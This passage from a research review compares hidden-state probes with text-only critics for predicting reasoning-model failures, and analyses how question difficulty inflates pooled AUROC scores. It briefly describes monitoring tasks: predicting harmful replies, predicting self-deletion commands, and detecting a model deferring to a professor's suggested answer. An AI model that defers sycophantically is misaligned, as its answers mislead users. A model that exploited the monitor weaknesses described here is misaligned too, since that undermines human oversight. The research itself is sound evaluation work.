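The main score for these tasks was the share of positive cases a detector flagged multiplied by the share of negative cases it did not flag. Random guessing gives 0.25, and answering yes every time gives zero. On the stopping task, GPT-5.2 answered yes in 93 to 100 per cent of cases in the transfer test, although yes was correct in half of them. A badly placed threshold therefore explains some of its failure, as it did for Qwen3-0.6B, but GPT-5.2's confidence ratings also ranked the cases poorly, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.62 even on familiar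 kinds of problems. On another task, predicting whether a model would issue a command to delete itself, GPT-5.2's ratings had an AUROC similar to the probes', and most of the difference in the main score came from the threshold.

The trained methods' advantage did not always depend on hidden states. TF-IDF, which uses only the text, and a type of probe were the only two methods that scored significantly above chance on new kinds of data across the seven main tasks. Both learned from labelled examples, whereas GPT-5.2 received at most a handful. Evidently some chains contain textual signs that a method based on word counts can learn but that a much more capable model misses when it has only instructions.

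The nine tasks concern what a model will do next, what influenced it or how a chain differs from its usual ones. None involves detecting errors in a chain, though an abandoned version of one task came closer. The researchers told the model that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and the detector had to judge whether the model had deferred to the professor. When the professor's answer could be wrong, GPT-5.2 as the detector reached an AUROC above 0.96, often by checking whether the model's answer was right. The researchers then made the task harder by attributing only correct answers to the professor. A detector may therefore be good at finding errors even if it is poor at predicting behaviour.

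Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, found a similar contrast between tasks. Their best probes predicted whether a reasoning model's final reply would be harmful with AUROCs of about 0.93 to 0.97 across seven models, while an 80-billion-parameter language model that read the chains scored 0.75 to 0.86. Only the probes had training data for this task. On mathematics, probes trained on *ProcessBench* reached only 0.66 to 0.76 on MATH and 0.31 to 0.76 on GSM8K.

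### Four conditions for a fair comparison

A fair test would give the text reader the question, because every hidden state in the chain already depends on it. The reader should also be at least as capable as the model that wrote the chain. Even a simple probe takes as input hidden states computed by an entire language model, so comparing it with a word count measures how much having a language model helps.

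The two detectors should learn from the same labelled chains. A probe learns what the researchers count as wrong from hundreds or thousands of examples, while a prompted critic has to infer it from a description. Training the critic on those examples would remove this difference, and fitting its decision threshold on them would remove part of it. The labels also need to be accurate. Chrabąszcz and colleagues note that one model's GSM8K score suffered because the scoring program required an exact match and the model often formatted its answers incorrectly. Evaluating a detector on such labels partly tests whether it can recognise badly formatted answers.

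None of these studies meets all four conditions. The table also includes work by Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, which comes closest in one respect because it compares the two kinds of detector on long chains from reasoning models.

| Study | Question given to the text reader | Capable text reader | Equal training data | Exact labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | No | No | Unclear | Partly |
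| Afzal and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Villuri and colleagues, yes-or-no task | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ivanova and colleagues | In some tasks | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Subhnil and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Mostly |

Tan and colleagues met at least the first three conditions when they had a larger model read a smaller model's answers, but those answers were short statements of fact.

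Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) compared a hidden-state probe with a text classifier in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. Both judged the same chains, which came from the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 working on hard mathematics problems. No problem appeared in both training and validation. The text classifier used eleven features, including the number and length of sentences, the position of the final answer and the frequency of checking and backtracking. It reached an AUROC of 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one, while the probe reached 0.81 for both.

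The probe's lead of 0.03 to 0.04 was statistically significant, but smaller than the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for concluding that a probe uses information in the hidden states. Adding the probe's prediction to the text features did improve detection, so the probe supplied some information that those features lacked. The text classifier never followed the mathematics or read the question, so a capable critic that does both could well match or outperform the probe.

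Subhnil and colleagues also asked whether probes can find the step that ruins a chain. They let the model continue from many points in each failed chain and looked for the first step after which it almost never reached the right answer, from that point or any later one. This step typically came 70 to 75 per cent of the way through. It need not be the first error, because a model may still be able to recover long after an early error.

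The probes were compared with a rule that uses only the chain's length and always points to the same fraction of it. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a single probe trained to find the step did no better than this rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five probes beat the rule under one of two training set-ups, which suggests that the hidden states hold some information about the step's location. The labels may have been too noisy for a single probe to show this, because they were based on only 4 to 16 continuations at each tested point. In addition, for about half of the chains, the hidden state stored for the last step was mistakenly taken from an earlier step. The result is therefore stronger evidence against these probes than against hidden states in general.

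This comparison did not include a critic either. The researchers have published their data, so a natural next test is to train a strong critic on the same chains, with the questions included, and measure how much the probe still adds.

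## Separating a failing attempt from a difficult question

Most comparisons between probes and text-only detectors pool chains that answer different questions. The wrong chains come mostly from hard questions and the right ones from easy questions, so a detector can score well by recognising hard questions, even if it detects nothing about the attempt itself. Suppose a model solves the tank problem in only one of ten attempts. A detector based only on difficulty would flag the correct chain, which reaches 45 litres, just as strongly as the nine that fail.

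### Two questions and twenty attempts

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, illustrate the objection with two questions that a model attempts ten times each. It gets nine attempts right on the easy question and one right on the hard question. Suppose a detector knows only which question it faces, and gives every attempt a suspicion score of 0 on the easy question and 1 on the hard one. The ten wrong attempts and ten right attempts form 100 pairs:

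| Wrong attempt | Right attempt | Pairs | Detector's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard question | Easy question | 81 | Correct |
| Hard question | Hard question | 9 | Tie |
| Easy question | Easy question | 9 | Tie |
| Easy question | Hard question | 1 | Wrong |

Ties count as half, so the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. But all 18 pairs of attempts at the same question are ties, so the within-problem AUROC is 0.5, and the detector cannot tell a right attempt from a wrong one on either question.

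Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general relationship:

AUROC_pooled = λ · AUROC_within + (1 − λ) · AUROC_between.

λ is the share of pairs in which both attempts answer the same question, which is 0.18 in the example. The detector ranks 81 of the other 82 pairs correctly, so the between-problem AUROC is 0.988. The weighted sum, 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988, gives 0.90 again.

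The within-problem part shrinks quickly as a test includes more questions. With 50 easy and 50 hard questions of the same kind, λ is 0.0036, and ranking every pair of attempts at the same question perfectly could add at most 0.0018 to the pooled score. With one attempt per question, λ is zero, so a pooled AUROC, however high, cannot show that a detector learned anything about the attempt.

Real data look much the same. Zhou and colleagues scored chains from five reasoning models by how strongly each model favoured its top choices for the next token. On average, 99 per cent of the pairs of one correct and one incorrect chain came from two different questions. The score ranked 80.1 per cent of those pairs correctly, but only 58.3 per cent of the pairs from the same question. The pooled AUROC of 0.799 therefore almost entirely reflects comparisons between different questions.

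### A prediction from four tokens

The objection matters most for claims that a model's hidden states reveal the outcome early. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) had Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solve 1,500 MATH problems, half from the two easiest levels and half from the two hardest. A linear probe on the first four tokens of reasoning predicted whether the answer would be correct, with an average AUROC of 0.84. David concluded that reasoning models assess their chances of success after only a few tokens.

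Qwen3-8B solved 85.1 per cent of the easy problems and 32.1 per cent of the hard ones. For that model, a detector given only the half each problem came from would have an AUROC of about 0.77. The probe scored 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half, so it detected more than the difference between the halves. But problems within each half also differ in difficulty. David compared the probe with token entropy and chain length, which did much worse, but not with a detector that uses only the question.

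The experiment also used only one greedy chain per problem, so it can't distinguish a failing attempt from a difficult question. Doing so requires sampling several attempts at each problem.

Sorting problems by difficulty level only partly separates a failing attempt from a difficult question, because each level still mixes problems a given model usually solves with ones it usually fails. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compared a probe with a language-model judge at each of the five MATH levels for three models. The probe outperformed the judge in all 15 comparisons, by 0.021 to 0.188, so its advantage extended to the harder levels.

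Bulut repeated David's test on public data that allow a stricter control. The data contain all 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 MATH problems, including the failures. Bulut ran the chains through a compressed copy of the model to obtain hidden states, then trained a probe using David's method. At the fourth token, the pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to David's result. Bulut then evaluated the same probe within each of the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong attempts. The average AUROC was 0.496 (95 per cent interval 0.466 to 0.527), and it stayed near chance at all ten points tested up to the 512th token.

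Reasoning models often open with stock phrases, which makes the result at the fourth token less surprising. If two attempts at the same question begin with the same four tokens, their hidden states at that point are identical, so no probe could tell them apart. The results at later tokens are more informative because the attempts have diverged by then.

The reconstruction also does not match David's whole curve. Its pooled AUROC fell to 0.586 by the 16th token, whereas David's stayed around 0.8 past the 100th. Bulut's explanation is that early hidden states carry information from the prompt, which fades as the model writes. David's models may have kept that information longer, or their later states may have held something that Bulut's probe did not detect. The reconstruction shows that a score like David's can arise without any information about the attempt, but it does not show that David's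 probe had none.

### What difficulty alone can predict

To measure how well difficulty alone predicts whether an attempt is correct, Bulut built a predictor that scores each attempt by the share of the model's other attempts at the same problem that were right. It uses neither the text of the chain nor the question. On 192,315 chains by DeepSeek-R1, covering 91,573 problems, it reached an AUROC of 0.873, although for 92 per cent of the problems it had only one other attempt to use. On graduate-level science questions answered by Llama-3.3-70B, it reached 0.917. The probe papers that Bulut cites report AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95.

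The predictor uses the correctness of the other attempts, so it can serve as a baseline but not as a practical detector. Its score also varies between data sets, and it reached 0.981 on the 128 problems in the reconstruction, where 255 other attempts were available. A probe's pooled score is therefore hard to interpret without a difficulty baseline on the same questions.

Bulut also ran a preregistered test on two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, of whether 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens, including entropy and changes in the hidden states, would improve on a baseline. The baseline used the identity of the model answering, the problem's topic and official difficulty level, and simple counts from its text. On held-out problems, adding the measurements raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85, a gain of 0.026 with a 95 per cent interval of −0.054 to +0.167.

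This null result is weak evidence against an early signal. The test covered only 33 attempts, and its interval includes both a sizeable gain and a small loss. The baseline already separated Gemma-4's right and wrong attempts perfectly, so there was nothing to improve for that model. The 15 measurements were crude summaries, and a probe on the full hidden states might have found more.

Bulut then looked for a signal that the reconstructed probe could have missed. Subtracting each problem's average hidden state removes most of what the attempts have in common, including difficulty. A probe trained on the remainder was at chance at the fourth token, reached 0.556 at the 32nd and then stayed between 0.52 and 0.54.

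With a separate probe for each problem, three of the 22 problems had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 at the fourth token, but they contained only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of the three, the failed chains were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without much reasoning. That difference in length is visible in the finished text. The problems with the most failures showed no signal.

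### Differences between attempts at the same question

Other studies found stronger signals within problems. Yuan and colleagues' probe on complete chains reached a pooled AUROC of 0.953 for Qwen2.5-3B. They also sampled five chains for each of 50 problems and compared the probe's scores for right and wrong chains on the problems that had both. The table gives the effect size d, the difference between the average scores divided by their spread. The last column gives a rough conversion of d to AUROC, assuming both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width.

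| Model | Problems with both outcomes | d | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Difficulty cannot explain these differences, but they are much smaller than the pooled scores suggest. For a reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1, the wrong chains looked slightly less suspect than the right ones (d = −0.30), though with 14 problems this could be chance. The control also covers only complete chains, which already contain any written error. Yuan and colleagues did not apply it to their first-step probe, their main evidence for an early hidden signal.

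The best evidence for an early signal comes from Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. Kirin gave logic questions to Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin then trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only attempts that had not yet stated an answer. The probe predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities.

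Much of that lead disappeared when Kirin controlled for difficulty. On 1,164 new questions, a baseline that combined token probabilities with six facts about the question, such as its length and the number of deductions it required, scored 0.681, and the hidden states alone scored 0.683. Using both raised the score to 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, but the interval for that gain just included zero.

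Kirin then compared right and wrong attempts at the same question. The probe ranked 74 per cent of 73 such pairs correctly, with an interval of 64 to 83 per cent, so the first 48 tokens contained information about the attempt. That information was also in the text, since a classifier based on word frequencies ranked 75 per cent of the same pairs correctly and a small language model trained to read the text ranked 72 per cent correctly.

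The probe seems to detect how early an attempt states its answer. Across a larger set of 237 pairs, it ranked 76 per cent correctly when the wrong attempt stated its answer first, but only 52 per cent otherwise. The failures were also unusually short in two of Bulut's three problems. The finding may not extend far beyond these logic questions. The probe ranked 53 per cent of pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57 per cent on another version of the model, neither clearly better than chance.

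*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports further positive results on programming tasks. It studies diffusion language models, which fill in a masked text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Probes on the models' hidden states had within-problem AUROCs of about 0.67 to 0.84 for finished programs. The highest score came from only 19 tasks, where token entropy did almost as well (0.838 against 0.842). For Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary code model, log-probability did slightly better than the probe. The hidden states therefore contained information about the attempt, but gave no consistent advantage over token probabilities.

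### Choosing one answer out of several

A detector that measures only a question's difficulty gives every attempt at that question the same score, so choosing the least suspect attempt is the same as choosing at random. The probe in the study by Yuan and colleagues performed much like such a detector. When it chose among 12 chains, it was six points more accurate than random choice for the smaller model and two points less accurate for the larger one.

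That is what we would expect if the probe were tracking question difficulty, but this explanation is only an inference. The researchers trained the probe on greedy chains, and it may instead have transferred poorly to sampled ones.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation directly in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. Their probes used the hidden state just before a reasoning model answered a factual question. For Qwen3-14B on one set of trivia questions, the pooled AUROC was 0.948 and the within-problem AUROC was 0.743. Across four question sets, the within-problem AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B. Scoring each answer by how often it came up among the ten attempts gave 0.637 and 0.669, respectively. So choosing the answer with the best probe score was about as accurate as a majority vote.

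The two kinds of information also appear at different times. Zhou and colleagues found that token probabilities near the start of a chain indicated which questions a model was likely to get right, but hardly distinguished correct from incorrect attempts at the same question. Probabilities near the end distinguished them somewhat better, but even those of the final answer's tokens reached only 0.633. An early warning based on token probabilities is therefore more likely to reflect a difficult question than a failing attempt.

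### Predictions before the first word

If a prediction of failure depends mostly on the question, it may be possible to make it before the model writes its chain. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with greedy decoding, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.84 over three sets of maths problems. Predictions from word frequencies in the question reached 0.64, and predictions from its length reached 0.61.

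The predictions became worse as the model reasoned more. The table shows results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model whose reasoning effort users can set. An answer counted as right if at least three of five attempts were right.

| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | AUROC of the probe | AUROC of word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

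At high effort, a small neural network recovered some of the loss, reaching 0.76. Part of the information was therefore still present in a form that a linear probe could not use.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also distinguished difficulty for the model from difficulty for people, using competition problems whose difficulty other researchers had estimated from students' results. The probes' predictions correlated at 0.83 to 0.87 with difficulty for students, but at only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. A baseline that uses official difficulty levels, as Bulut's preregistered test did, therefore misses part of what makes a question hard for a particular model.

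For the same reason, a probe can be more accurate than a classifier based only on the question, even when the probe has no information about the attempt. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) compared the two on factual questions. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probe was 21 to 25 percentage points more accurate than the best of four predictors based on features of the question. The comparison was made before the model began to answer, so the probe's whole advantage came from a better estimate of the model's knowledge.

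Kirin's study included a stricter baseline that combined facts about the question with the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt. Adding the first 48 tokens of reasoning still improved the AUROC by 0.049, with an interval of 0.008 to 0.089. This is more direct evidence that the opening of a chain adds information beyond what the model's state already indicated about the question.

### The same objection to text-only detectors

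Written chains also reflect how difficult the question is. They usually restate part of the question, and their wording shows its topic. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that reasoning models propose hypotheses more often on harder MATH problems and in longer chains. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. A detector based on length or hypotheses can therefore predict failure just by recognising that a problem is hard.

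Some features of the text still predict failure when the question is held fixed. Abandoned steps do so in the study by Feng and colleagues, as do hedges on one of the two tasks in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*. Many other results for wording and length don't control for the question, so their pooled scores, like those of probes, may reflect how difficult the question is rather than whether the attempt is failing.

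A critic can also benefit from recognizing difficult questions. If it gives every chain about olympiad geometry a higher error score than any chain about shopping, its pooled AUROC for wrong answers will rise even though it hasn't checked any reasoning. Asking the critic to locate the first error is a better test, because a question's difficulty does not reveal which step is wrong. For example, a critic that points out that a quarter of 60 is 15, not 12, has found an error in the attempt, however hard the question was.

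### When knowing the difficulty is enough

A difficulty signal is still useful for decisions about questions, such as which model should answer. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to choose among two smaller models and GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of effort. For each question, a program picked the option with the highest value of

p − k·c,

where p is the option's estimated chance of success, c is its cost, and k sets how much the cost matters. On MATH, this matched the 92 per cent accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort for about 70 per cent less money. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, it matched that model's 93.3 per cent accuracy at 37 per cent lower cost.

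Another decision is how many attempts to make. Zhou and colleagues kept sampling until 32 chains had begun with high certainty, up to a limit of 256 attempts. This used 82 per cent fewer tokens than always writing 256 chains, while majority-vote accuracy fell only from 78.7 to 78.4 per cent.

Estimating a question's difficulty can also make a model's stated confidence more accurate. Xi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to state their probe's estimate for each attempt as its confidence. On unfamiliar question sets, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.542 to 0.113. The gap was slightly smaller, at 0.099, when they instead trained it on each question's average estimate, which ignores differences between attempts.

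Answers to hard questions are more often wrong, so the same information can help a person decide which answers to check first. But it does not show whether trying again would help. The model should start again if it made a faulty attempt at a manageable question, but a question beyond its ability needs a stronger model or a person. Some questions need only a higher token limit. In Bulut's experiments, Ministral-3 solved none of one group of problems within 1,024 tokens but 79 per cent within 8,192, whereas Gemma-4 solved only 10 to 12 per cent of its own group whatever the limit.
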